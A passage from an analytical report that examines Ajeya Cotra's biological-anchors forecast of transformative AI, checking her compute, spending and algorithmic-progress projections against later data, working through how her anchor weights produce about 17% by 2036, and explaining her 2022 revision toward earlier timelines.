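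Cotra lengthened these to between 2 and 3.5 years because she doubted that progress on a transformative model would be so fast. She left "massive room for judgment" about the size and even the direction of the adjustment, and expected many readers to choose other values. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, she says she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of the model.

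### What becomes affordable by 2036

Multiplying the price and spending projections gives affordable computation before any improvement in algorithms:

**2025: 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar × $1 billion = 4 × 10^26 FLOP**

**2036: 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar × $45 billion ≈ 4 × 10^29 FLOP**

Affordable computation therefore grows by three orders of magnitude in eleven years, with a factor of 21 from cheaper computation and a factor of 45 from higher spending. If spending doubled every 2.5 years, the total for 2036 would be about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The logistic curve for spending would also reduce that total slightly.

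The table below compares these amounts with the median requirements in Cotra's report. Each gap is the number of orders of magnitude by which affordable computation exceeds the anchor's median, so a negative number means a shortfall. The gaps were calculated for this report and do not come from Cotra's spreadsheet. The last column includes eleven years of algorithmic progress at each anchor's halving time.

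| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Gap in 2025 | Gap in 2036, same algorithms | Gap in 2036, better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | −4.4 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | −6.9 | −3.9 | −2.8 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | −7.9 | −4.9 | −3.2 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | −11.4 | −8.4 | −6.7 |
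| Evolution | 10^41 | −14.4 | −11.4 | −9.7 |

In 2025 no anchor's median is affordable. By 2036 a developer could afford about 350 times the lifetime anchor's median computation and about half the short-horizon anchor's. The genome anchor's median is still about 600 times the affordable amount, and the medium-horizon anchor's about 1,700 times, but both distributions are wide enough that some of their probability falls below that amount. The other two medians are millions or billions of times the affordable amount.

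Counting algorithmic progress from 2020 onward would add 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude to the last column. The short-horizon anchor's median would then become affordable shortly before 2036. Whether the other anchors' medians become affordable by that date would not change.

### The largest run of 2025

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. Cotra had projected 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest run of that year. Her figure was only about 20% lower, even though the largest runs had grown several thousandfold from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP. Epoch's estimate could easily be off by more than that difference.

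Some later forecasts were less accurate than Cotra's. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which had more recent data, gave a central estimate of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025 and an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used more than three times that upper bound.

Hadshar's comparison uses forecasts from a tournament on risks to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record at predicting world events, and just over 30 of them answered each question about computation. Their median forecasts implied that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest run would double only every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024. With those values and a starting year of 2025, Cotra's formula gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP of affordable computation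 in 2036, which is less than xAI used in 2025.

Many of these forecasters started from the cost of current training runs and predicted a modest increase. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million and that large companies were cutting back. Cotra had asked what companies could afford if they came to believe in the technology. Her approach did much better on this question, although one year is a limited test.

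### Growth after 2025

Cotra expected growth to slow sharply after 2025, so the close match in that year does not confirm the rest of her projection. To get from GPT-3 to her 2025 figure, training computation has to grow about 5.3 times a year. After that, her price and spending trends together give growth of only about 1.9 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training computation at frontier developers has grown 4.8 times a year since 2020, close to her expectation for the first five years.

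It could continue at about that pace for a while. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, with electric power likely to be the first constraint and chip supply the second. On Cotra's trends, affordable computation is only about 9 × 10^27 FLOP in 2030 and doesn't reach 2 × 10^29 until about 2035. Developers may not be willing to pay for a run that large in 2030, when it would cost about $125 billion at the prices Cotra projected in 2020, or about $13 billion with her corrected starting price.

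There are also reasons to expect the slowdown. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training runs and thinks that runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to expand their hardware faster to maintain the same growth. *Slowdown After 2028*, a commentary on the same trends, projects that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. On a logarithmic scale, that would reduce growth from 4.8 times a year to between 1.5 and 1.7 times, a little below Cotra's rate.

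If the slowdown comes at the beginning of that period, two more years of growth at 4.8 times a year from Grok 4, then nine at the slower rates, would give between 4 × 10^29 and about 10^30 FLOP in 2036. Cotra's 2036 figure is at the bottom of this range. She may have expected the slowdown too early, but her figure does not look too high unless growth slows even sooner or more severely.

### Price and spending taken separately

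Cotra's total for 2025 could be nearly right even if the price and spending projections behind it were both wrong. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost $1.25 billion at her original price and about $130 million at the price she adopted in 2022. The 2022 price appears closer to the truth. Hadshar reports that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy had exceeded even Cotra's revised value for 2025.

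Spending, however, was behind her projection. By 2023 the most expensive known training run had cost more than the $35 million that superforecasters expected for 2024, but less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. In 2022 Cotra said that a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become somewhat less likely because a market downturn had hurt technology companies badly. Her two errors were in opposite directions, and the total computation she projected came close to the amount used to train Grok 4.

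Costs are hard to compare, partly because a developer can use the same machines for many training runs. The price of building a large data centre shows how much a company is willing to invest, but only a share of it belongs to any one run. Cotra's $1 billion refers to the computation in a single run, so comparing it with the price of a whole data centre would make spending appear much higher than it was by her definition.

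Cotra's forecasts of rates of change look better than her forecasts of 2025 levels. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an Epoch AI trend in which computation per dollar grows 1.39 times a year, compared with the 1.32 times implied by Cotra's halving time. The two rates would differ by less than a factor of two by 2036. Astral Codex Ten also judges her "pretty close" on both spending and price, based on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's and had similar inputs.

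Crox's comparison lists the length of training runs as a separate source of growth, which Cotra's model leaves out. The omission matters less because a run that lasts twice as long on the same rented hardware costs twice as much, so her model counts it as higher spending.

### The projection that missed by most

Cotra's largest error so far was on algorithms. Her halving times amount to an improvement of 22% to 41% a year. Astral Codex Ten rounds this to 30% and compares it with a measured 200% a year between 2020 and 2025, which means a given amount of computation became three times as effective each year. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies effectiveness by less than four, while 200% a year multiplies it by about 240. The gap is almost two orders of magnitude and grows each year the rates differ. The error in the 2025 price was about one order of magnitude and does not compound in the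 same way.

Other studies of language models also indicate that Cotra's halving times were too long for that kind of task. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of two to 22 months. Even 22 months is shorter than Cotra's shortest halving time, which was 24 months.

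In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a faster rate of about six times a year, or a halving time of less than five months. The uncertainty was wide, and other estimates from that year were both lower and higher. The superforecasters of 2022 had expected a halving time of 1.6 years for networks that classify photographs. This was the only input on which they were more optimistic than Cotra, and their forecast was closer to the later measurements, though it covered only that narrow task.

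Cotra's ceilings also look too low if the measurements for language models apply. Five years of progress at the measured rate would be a 240-fold improvement, or about 2.4 orders of magnitude, which is more than the two orders of magnitude she allowed by 2100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

### Why narrow tasks may not carry over

None of these studies measured the training requirement for a transformative model, and Cotra gave several reasons for expecting it to fall more slowly than the requirements they did measure. Researchers who work on image classification have a clear score and can try ideas until it improves. Nobody could do this for a transformative model, so its requirement could fall only when an idea that reduced the computation needed to train an image classifier or a language model also happened to help with the larger task. A transformative model might also need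 several abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement. If progress on one did little for the others, researchers would have to make training more efficient for each of them before the total requirement halved.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the rate of progress should have been adjusted up, not down. Later research found that the measured rate varies by about a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less computation. Harder tasks at the frontier leave more such improvements to find, so a rate based on AlexNet would underestimate progress there.

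The measurements for language models support this argument over Cotra's adjustment. Writing sensible text requires a much wider range of abilities than sorting photographs, yet progress was faster in language models. But the measurements may not apply to every anchor, because predicting text has a very short horizon. A new method that cuts the computation needed for that kind of learning to a tenth might not do the same for the skills that the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors assume.

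The measured progress therefore applies most directly to the short-horizon anchor. Dividing its median of 10^31 FLOP by 240 gives about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. On Cotra's original price and spending trends, a developer could afford that much computation in about 2032, even if algorithms had stopped improving in 2025.

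## How the anchor weights produce the probability by 2036

Faster progress on short-horizon tasks affects the forecast only to the extent that the short-horizon anchor has weight. Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of her work, and that almost all the criticism she received was about them. Her critics thought either that the lifetime anchor would turn out to be right or that anything less than evolution's computation probably wouldn't be enough. They seldom wanted to move an anchor by a few orders of magnitude.

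Cotra had noticed a similar split before she wrote the report. Some people thought TAI could arrive any day, because a computer as powerful as a brain was already cheap. Others thought that deep learning would never produce TAI and that it was perhaps 70 years away. She thought nobody knew enough to hold either view firmly, so she used the weights to spread her probability over both views and everything between them.

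### The weights and the reasons for them

In 2020 Cotra put 5% on the lifetime anchor, 20% on the short-horizon network, 30% on the medium-horizon network and 15% on the long-horizon one. The genome and evolution anchors got 10% each, and the remaining 10% went to the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. Each anchor's weight is the probability that it describes the route that would work with the least computation. If the lifetime anchor's computation is enough, evolution's would be enough too, but nobody would need to use that much.

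The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight. Cotra treated the long horizon as the conservative default. If researchers find nothing better, a developer with enough money could train a model directly on tasks that each last about a subjective year. She thought researchers probably would find something better, so she put 50 of the 65 percentage points on the short and medium horizons.

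Cotra was unwilling to assume that the horizons of existing systems would be enough. In 2015, researchers trained programs to play Atari games with settings that made them optimize for only the next seven seconds. By 2020, the equivalent period for StarCraft and Dota 2 was several minutes. She expected horizons to keep growing as researchers took on harder, more realistic tasks, which is a reason to put more weight on the medium horizon than on the short one.

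She told Filan that she would put a lot more weight on the short-horizon anchor if a model learned a certain kind of puzzle game with much less computation than the game's horizon implies. A good player would take an hour per level and get no score until the level is solved. The horizon of such a game should be between half an hour and an hour.

Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10% because nobody builds models the way it assumes. The nearest existing attempts, such as automated searches for better network designs, did not seem to her to have worked very well.

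The 10% weight on the evolution anchor covers the possibility that researchers' methods are hardly better than natural selection at finding intelligence. Cotra's reasons for thinking that evolution searched wastefully are also reasons to doubt that researchers would need as much computation as evolution used.

Cotra's analysis assumes that some amount of computation in the biological range would be enough, meaning that researchers who suddenly had it could work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. "None of these" is the hypothesis that this assumption is false. Someone who gives the assumption only a 10% chance can't get more than 10% out of the model for any date this century. Cotra gave it 90%. She thought breakthroughs might bring TAI forward, but she did not think TAI depended on them.

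She made a small allowance for them by letting the 10% shrink to 3% by 2100 and dividing the difference among the anchors in proportion to their weights. When Filan asked how much this mattered, she held the figure at 10%, and the probability by 2100 fell from about 80% to about 70%. If the 10% shrinks in a straight line from 2025, the anchors gain about one percentage point of weight by 2036, which adds only about 0.2 points to the total probability by that year.

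The lifetime anchor has the smallest weight and the most determined supporters. The argument over it comes later, after an explanation of how much the probability depends on this anchor.

### The output year by year

With these weights, Cotra's spreadsheet gives the following probabilities.

| Year | Probability that a transformative model is affordable by then |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 5.2% |
| 2030 | 7.7% |
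| 2031 | 9.1% |
| 2032 | 10.6% |
| 2036 | 17.4% |
| 2050 | about 47% |
| 2100 | about 78% |

The probability passes 10% between 2031 and 2032. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the report and of Yudkowsky's attack on it, gives the year as 2031.

The yearly increase in probability grows from about 1.3 points between 2028 and 2030 to about 1.7 between 2032 and 2036, and to a little over 2 between 2036 and 2050. Affordable computation grows at a fairly steady rate on a logarithmic scale, so the acceleration comes from how the requirements are distributed. In the late 2020s, a developer can afford only enough computation to meet the unusually low requirements under each neural network anchor. By the mid-2030s, affordable computation is close to the middle of the short-horizon distribution, where each further order of magnitude adds more probability.

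### Which anchors the 17% comes from

The table below uses Cotra's medians and trends to estimate how much each anchor adds to the total. The estimate treats the probability under each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It uses her halving times for algorithms and assumes that spending doubles every 2.5 years, the value Hadshar lists as the model's input. The lifetime and evolution curves have the spread of five orders of magnitude that Cotra describes, and the lifetime curve includes her cut at the low end. The other spreads, 3.3 orders of magnitude for the neural networks and 2.5 for the genome, are guesses chosen to bring the total for 2036 close to the spreadsheet's.

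| Anchor | Weight | Estimated chance of being affordable by 2036 | Points added by 2030 | Points added by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 63% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 42% | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 14% | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Genome | 10% | 11% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 1.6% | under 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Evolution | 10% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
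| None of these | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated total | 100% | | 7.6 | 17.2 |
| Cotra's spreadsheet | | | 7.7 | 17.4 |

The parts add up to 17.2%, close to the spreadsheet's 17.4%, but this is only weak evidence for the guessed spreads because they were chosen to match that total. Other years provide a better test. The same spreads give 5.6% by 2028, 7.6% by 2030 and 10.2% by 2032, each within half a percentage point of the spreadsheet. Any single entry for 2036 could still be off by about a percentage point. For example, wider neural network distributions would lower the short-horizon entry slightly and raise the medium-horizon entry by more.

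The short-horizon anchor has only a fifth of the weight but accounts for about half of the total probability by 2036. Its median estimate of the training compute required is slightly above what would be available in 2036, but a large part of its distribution is below that level.

The lifetime anchor adds about three percentage points to the probability by 2036. By then a developer could afford far more than the anchor's median compute requirement, but the distribution is so wide that more than a third of its probability is on requirements that would still be unaffordable. The anchor has a weight of 5%, so it could add at most five points even if every requirement were affordable.

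The medium horizon has the largest weight but adds only about four percentage points to the probability by 2036. Its contribution roughly quadruples between 2030 and 2036, while the short horizon's doubles and the lifetime anchor's grows by half. In 2030 the lifetime anchor contributes about twice as much as the medium horizon, but by 2036 it contributes less. A dispute about the lifetime anchor therefore affects a forecast for 2028 or 2030 more than one for 2036.

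The long-horizon and evolution anchors together add less than half a percentage point to the probability by 2036. Those two anchors and the 10% assigned to none of the anchors make up 35% of the total weight.

### What happens when the weights move

Moving weight from one anchor to another changes the total by a simple amount:

**Change in probability = weight moved × (chance under the new anchor − chance under the old one)**

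Cotra's spreadsheet gives the short horizon a weight of 20% and the long horizon 15%, but Epoch AI's text reverses the two. The spreadsheet's weights are the right ones for explaining the 2036 output. Using Epoch's weights instead would move five points of weight from an anchor with a 42% chance of transformative AI by 2036 to one with a 1.6% chance, which would lower the total by about two points, to 15.4%. It would also lower the figure for 2030 to about 6.7%. Epoch's own table gives about 8% before 2030, which fits the spreadsheet's weights.

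Weight on an anchor that is out of reach dilutes the early probability, and it makes no difference how far out of reach the anchor is. Suppose the 35 points on the long horizon, evolution and none of these contribute nothing by 2036, which is nearly true. Spreading them over the other four anchors in proportion gives

**17.4% ÷ 0.65 ≈ 27%**

Cotra's model also implies this for someone who agrees with her about everything else but is sure that one of the four anchors that require the least compute is right. Two people can therefore differ by about ten percentage points on the probability by 2036 solely because they give different weights to hypotheses under which transformative AI is very unlikely by then.

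With everything else unchanged, moving ten percentage points of weight from the evolution anchor to the short-horizon anchor raises the probability by 2036 by about four points, to roughly 21%. Moving them to the long-horizon anchor instead would hardly change it.

The probability by 2036 is less sensitive to scepticism about the whole approach than the model's many uncertain inputs might suggest. A sceptic can raise the weight on "none of these", the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Raising it to 50% and shrinking the other weights in proportion gives just under 10% by 2036. Karnofsky's threshold for treating AI as a high priority is about 10%, so a weight slightly below 50% would still reach it.

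Cotra checked her weights by first giving every anchor the same weight, and told Filan that she would have been nervous if the result had looked very different from her final one. She also tried weighting only the three neural network anchors, equally. Both checks gave results similar to her own for 30 years out, and the median hardly moved. Filan pointed out that she had said she cared most about the early years, and she agreed that equal weights on all the anchors gave quite different results over the first five and ten years.

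Using the estimates in the table, putting 15% on each of the six anchors raises the probability by 2028 from 5.6% to about 8%, and the probability by 2036 from 17% to about 20%. Nearly all of the increase by 2028 comes from tripling the weight on the lifetime anchor. By 2036, the lower weights on the short and medium horizons offset more of that increase. Equal weights on only the three neural network anchors, with 10% still on none of the six, give about 17% by 2036, almost the same as the original figure. Cotra's weights are therefore less unusual than they may seem, and her only large departure from equal weighting that affects the 2036 figure is the low weight she gives the lifetime anchor.

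### The dispute over the lifetime anchor

Supporters of the lifetime anchor argue that existing systems are a poor guide because they learn narrow tasks from badly ordered data. A model that learned everything a person learns, in a sensible order, might pick up the basics quickly. It could eventually take over its own learning and learn more efficiently than the standard training method allows. Cotra wasn't persuaded by the versions of this argument she had heard from people who believed it, but she gave their judgment some weight.

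Others, who expected TAI within about five years, objected to her cut at the low end. They told her that markets are not as efficient as her reasoning assumed and that she was ruling out their view before looking at the evidence. She conceded to Filan that she sort of was, though "not in an absolute sense", since the cut gets gentler as the cost rises.

A reader commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines* called the report the best thing written on the subject, but thought the whole distribution of requirements should be substantially lower. He also worried that it would fall faster than the report projected.

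Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental. He doubts that a biological quantity can determine the computing requirement at all. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of his side of the dispute, quotes a challenge to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but only the technology of 2006. The challenge is meant to show that a modest surplus of computation does not make up for missing ideas. If so, new ideas could also cut the requirement drastically, perhaps from near the total computation of evolution to near that of a childhood. *Biological Anchors* notes that he offered even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

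Cotra's model has no good way to represent a fall of that size. The evolution and lifetime medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and she lets algorithms improve any anchor by at most five orders of magnitude by 2100. She also keeps the relative weights on the anchors fixed. She told Filan that she could have modelled breakthroughs by letting the weights change, with perhaps a 5% chance in 2020 that researchers knew how to make the lifetime anchor work and a 50% chance by 2080. She left this out because she would have had to make up the path between those two figures and did not think it was important.

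On those illustrative numbers, if the weight on the lifetime anchor rose in a straight line from 5% to 50% over the 60 years, it would be 17% by 2036. The total probability by 2036 would then be about 23%, several points higher than if the weight stayed fixed, even though most of the change in weight would come later.

Her main argument against the lifetime anchor is that existing models learn slowly. For the anchor to be right, models would have to start learning faster, and there was little time for that to happen before the early years of the forecast.

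Filan asked whether psychology could help. Psychologists have long argued about how much of the human mind is inborn or learned, and evidence that nearly all of it is learned might seem to favour the lifetime anchor. Cotra had deliberately avoided that literature, which she expected to be a mess, and she doubted that it would settle the matter. Even if people learn nearly everything they know during their lives, evolution's computation may have gone into producing a very efficient way to learn. A developer would then have to find that way of learning before a lifetime's computation was enough.

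Cotra uses the market argument both as her reason for the cut and as part of her reason for giving what remains of the lifetime anchor a low weight. Because she uses it twice, it is weaker support for the 5% weight than it seems. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and much less of the others. If every anchor started at 15%, evidence that strong should reduce the lifetime anchor's weight to about 11%. The rest of the reduction, from about 11% to 5%, has to rest on the argument about learning efficiency.

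That argument is good, and later evidence also counts against the low end of the anchor. After the cut, about a quarter of the lifetime distribution was on requirements below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. No model trained at that scale has had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra defines the requirement by the methods of 2020. Supporters can reply that developers still use wasteful training methods, so nobody has yet tried what the anchor describes. But to claim that better methods will reach human efficiency is to claim that algorithms will improve faster, and the model should account for that in the halving times rather than in the anchor's weight.

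The effect of this dispute on the probability by 2036 depends on how much a critic would change the lifetime anchor's weight. Dropping the anchor and redistributing its 5% weight proportionally among the others lowers the total from 17% to about 15%. Raising its weight to 15% gives about 22%. Raising it to 25% gives about 27%, as much as removing all 35 percentage points of weight on the long horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and "none of these".

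Cotra's assumptions about markets affect more than this one anchor, and few other judgments in the report change the early probability as much. She told Filan that if she had given little credit to markets and expected TAI to arrive suddenly, her timelines would have been at least about five years shorter, and maybe ten. The model's probability rises by about two percentage points a year after 2036, so moving the whole forecast five years earlier would raise the 2036 figure from 17% to roughly 28%.

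According to a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, the anchors fit well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. If so, most of the forecast's problems came from other parts of the calculation.

### From 17% to 15%

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gives roughly 15% as her bottom line from the modelling exercise. She puts it about two points below the model's output because of what the model leaves out.

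Some of the omitted considerations are reasons to expect TAI later. When people try to spell out how a particular anchor would work in practice, they tend to find new problems, such as unreliable models or training trends that stop holding at larger scales. Other considerations, such as routes to TAI that need fewer resources, are reasons to expect it sooner.

Cotra thought the two sets roughly cancelled out around the median. They do not cancel out by 2036, because there is less time for the research needed to find a route that needs less computation, while unexpected problems can delay a project at any date.

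Filan raised another possible delay. A training run of 10^30 FLOP would take more than 300 years on a machine that performs 10^20 FLOP per second, so a developer might be able to pay for a run long before anyone could finish it. More machines help only if they can work on different data at the same time. Cotra replied that they often can. She said that with 100 million data points, the most effective method is surprisingly often to process 100,000 at once and adjust the model only 1,000 times. She thought this would probably work for the anchors that require small or moderate amounts of compute, but was unsure about the evolution anchor and the anchors with the longest horizons. Those anchors add almost nothing to the probability by 2036, so the delay would mostly affect the later part of the forecast.

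Her correction for 2036, from 17.4% to 15%, is mild. It implies about an 86% chance that TAI exists by 2036 if the computation is affordable by then. It also equals a delay of about a year and a half, since the output reaches 15% in the second half of 2034. A developer could easily need that long to assemble the hardware, complete the run and put the model to use, even if nothing went wrong. Expecting serious difficulties with data or reliability would therefore justify a larger correction.

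Neither number is very precise. In 2021, Cotra had the spreadsheet open when she told Filan that its 2036 output was about 20%. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique of how Karnofsky used her report and others, lists her best guess as 18%. It also quotes her view that anything from about 2% to about 45% by 2036 could be defensible. The medians she considered plausible ranged from around 2040 (most aggressive) to around 2090 (most conservative).

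Changing the weights alone can cover most of that range, but only if the weights are extreme. Putting all the weight on the evolution anchor gives about 2%, and putting it all on the short-horizon anchor gives about 42%. Reaching 45% by raising the lifetime anchor's weight and shrinking the others in proportion would require giving the lifetime anchor more than 60%. Someone who believes a number near the top of Cotra's range therefore probably also disagrees with her about the requirements, the price of computation or the pace of algorithmic progress.

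## What the 2022 update changed

In August 2022, Cotra more than doubled her probability of TAI by 2036 and moved her median date ten years earlier. The table compares the new forecast with the old one. All entries are her stated views except the 2020 figure for 2030, which comes from her spreadsheet.

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | about 8% | about 15% |
| Probability by 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
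| Probability by 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Year the probability reaches 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| Year the probability reaches 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

The new forecast is narrower as well as earlier. The probability rises from 10% to 60% over 24 years, compared with 32 years in the old forecast. Cotra measured the width over this range, rather than over the middle half of the distribution, because she thinks the early end matters more and is easier to reason about.

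### A threefold change in the odds

To measure the size of the revision, Cotra compared odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

**(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05**

Under Bayes' rule, new information multiplies someone's odds on an event by how much more likely that information is if the event will happen than if it won't. Cotra's roughly threefold increase in odds therefore implies that, by her own reckoning, everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Evidence that strong would move someone from 50% to 75%.

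The revision is proportionally largest for the 2030s. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.5 for 2050, and about 2 for 2030 if the starting figure is the spreadsheet's 8%.

Very little of this evidence was new. Cotra wrote that most of the changes came from thinking and from talking to people, and she credited Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson with particular points. Her views may simply have followed those of the people around her, whose timelines had also shortened over those two years.

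A reader of the 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective raised this suspicion in the comments, but the exchange with the blog's author did not settle it. The author replied that he had looked into it and now doubted it, since Cotra had only one relevant study of algorithms to work from and little freedom to choose another number. The reader answered that her 2022 post lists several other reasonable changes to the model, all of which shorten the forecast, so she had plenty of freedom in 2020.

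Cotra herself acknowledged that bias could have affected her revision. She thought she might be updating too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier self look unreasonable. But other pressures could have pushed her toward shorter timelines. Most of her friends already believed in short timelines, which made their career choices, and hers, look better. For two years she had constantly heard that her forecast was too late and hardly ever that it was too early, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have said it was too early. She also spent far more time imagining fast AI progress than slow progress.

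### Personal probabilities, with no rerun behind them

Cotra based the 2022 forecast on her own judgment and published no new spreadsheet output with it. She expected the numbers to be volatile and called putting figures on timelines "kind of insane and stressful".

Cotra does not appear to have rerun the model afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective mentions no rerun by her, but it describes two calculations by other people. Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, and its median was 2043 instead of 2053. John Crox later put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030. Neither calculation reproduces Cotra's 35%, because neither uses the set of changes she had in mind.

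The new figure had less practical effect than Open Philanthropy's reliance on the old one would suggest. In theory, Cotra wrote, it was a reason to move money to AI from other causes, such as biological risks. But Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI risk and was limited by its capacity to find and assess grants. Cotra expected the main change to be that she would be less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people.

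### A lower bar

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with what a transformative model must be able to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Running many copies would add an enormous number of scientists, whose work would speed up progress in all areas of technology.

By 2022 Cotra thought that a model could be transformative if it automated most of the work in machine learning research and engineering. AI would then improve much faster, and the resulting systems could automate science and the rest of the economy. In her simplified example, human researchers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, but only one year if they suddenly acquired AI developers that made the field move ten times as fast.

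Automating AI development alone should take a smaller model than automating every field, and Cotra also thought that AI development was unusually well suited to training on short tasks. These differences change two inputs to her training formula, model size and task length. Under that formula, a model a tenth of the size takes about 1/63 as much compute to train.

Cotra kept the same definition of TAI, so the 2020 and 2022 forecasts are about the same event. She lowered her estimate of the least capable model that would lead to it. But the new route adds a step, because a system that automates AI research still has to produce the systems that transform the economy, and both steps have to happen before the end of 2036.

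How long the extra step takes depends on what limits AI research. One commenter objected that Cotra was treating human labour as the bottleneck, when computing power limits even many small experiments and matters most in work on the largest models. If so, automating the human work might speed up research less than Cotra assumed. In Cotra's example, if the speed-up were twofold instead of tenfold, getting from the AI developer to the AI scientist would take five years instead of one. The AI developer would then have to exist by about 2031, rather than about 2035, to meet the 2036 deadline.

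Another reader accepted that automated search would find improvements, since AI research offers a well-defined set of small changes to try. But he doubted that small changes to network designs and training procedures would add up to an explosion, because the easy ones would run out. Getting from automated AI research to automated science might require a new and far more efficient way of learning, which would be much harder to find by search.

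These are good objections to a tenfold speed-up, but they are weaker against the claim that automating one field takes less computation than automating every field, which is the claim that lowers the training requirement.

### Training on short tasks

The 2020 report used long horizons mainly because Cotra thought a model would need meta-learning, a slow form of training, to pick up unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. This raised her median estimate of the effective horizon to several subjective hours.

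By 2022, Cotra had seen little evidence that training a model to learn new skills took less compute than she had thought. Some people cited as evidence language models that pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, such as two sentences translated from English into French. Cotra replied that a bilingual person would see that pattern immediately, so the example doesn't show how much compute it would take to train a model to learn a skill that takes a person weeks.

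Others cited EfficientZero, a system that learned a set of video games from a couple of hours of play each. She thought the comparison with human players was misleading. EfficientZero used those two hours to learn how the game worked, for instance that a paddle moves left and right, and then searched for good moves. A person watching the game would understand that much in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds. A commenter thought her own comparison was also unfair, because the person has already spent years watching objects move and collide.

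Cotra would have been impressed by a model that trained on a variety of video games and then played an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours. She would also have been impressed by a model that performed well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

She changed her mind for a different reason. If the first transformative models only have to accelerate AI research, they may not need to learn new skills efficiently at all. They can train on far more code than any human programmer will ever read:

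- the public code on sites such as GitHub, and the private code of AI companies;
- records of what software engineers type as they work;
- exercises written for the purpose, including some that slightly smaller models generate.

Cotra added that code contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind the result. She still expected AI systems to learn efficiently eventually, but now thought this would probably happen after inefficiently trained coding models had already sped up the research.

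In 2021 Cotra told Filan that she would give the short-horizon anchor much more weight if a model learned long puzzles with surprisingly little computation. She gave it more weight in 2022 without seeing such a result, because she had lowered the bar for what a transformative model must do. This part of the revision is therefore only as strong as the argument for the lower bar. Someone who thinks that a transformative model must master unfamiliar work across the economy has no reason to make the same change.

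### A brain-sized language model

Because of the lower bar, Cotra also reconsidered the very bottom of the short-horizon range. The midpoint of that range was about 32 subjective seconds, but a language model gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about one second.

In 2022 Cotra gave significant weight to a separate hypothesis, which she called GPT-N, that the training requirement is about what it would take to scale a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Under this hypothesis, developers could also do other things to the model, such as training it further by trial and error, provided that this needed orders of magnitude less data than the original training run. Cotra thought the hypothesis was most likely to come true in this way.

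Cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one second lowers the short-horizon median from 10^31 FLOP to about 3 × 10^29. If prices, spending and algorithmic progress follow her original trends, a developer could afford the lower amount in about 2033 and the higher amount in about 2038. The shorter horizon therefore moves the date from after 2036 to before it.

Data may be a harder constraint on GPT-N than money. The short-horizon anchor needs about 22 trillion data points, but one commenter cited an estimate that only about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text were publicly available for training. He pointed to audio, video and human feedback as other sources, and noted that developers short of data can use more computation instead. Another reader expected researchers to find ways to use less data now that this had become the obvious thing to work on. Cotra's formula does not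 limit the supply of data, so adding a limit could only delay the date when GPT-N becomes feasible.

### Investment, scaling and benchmarks

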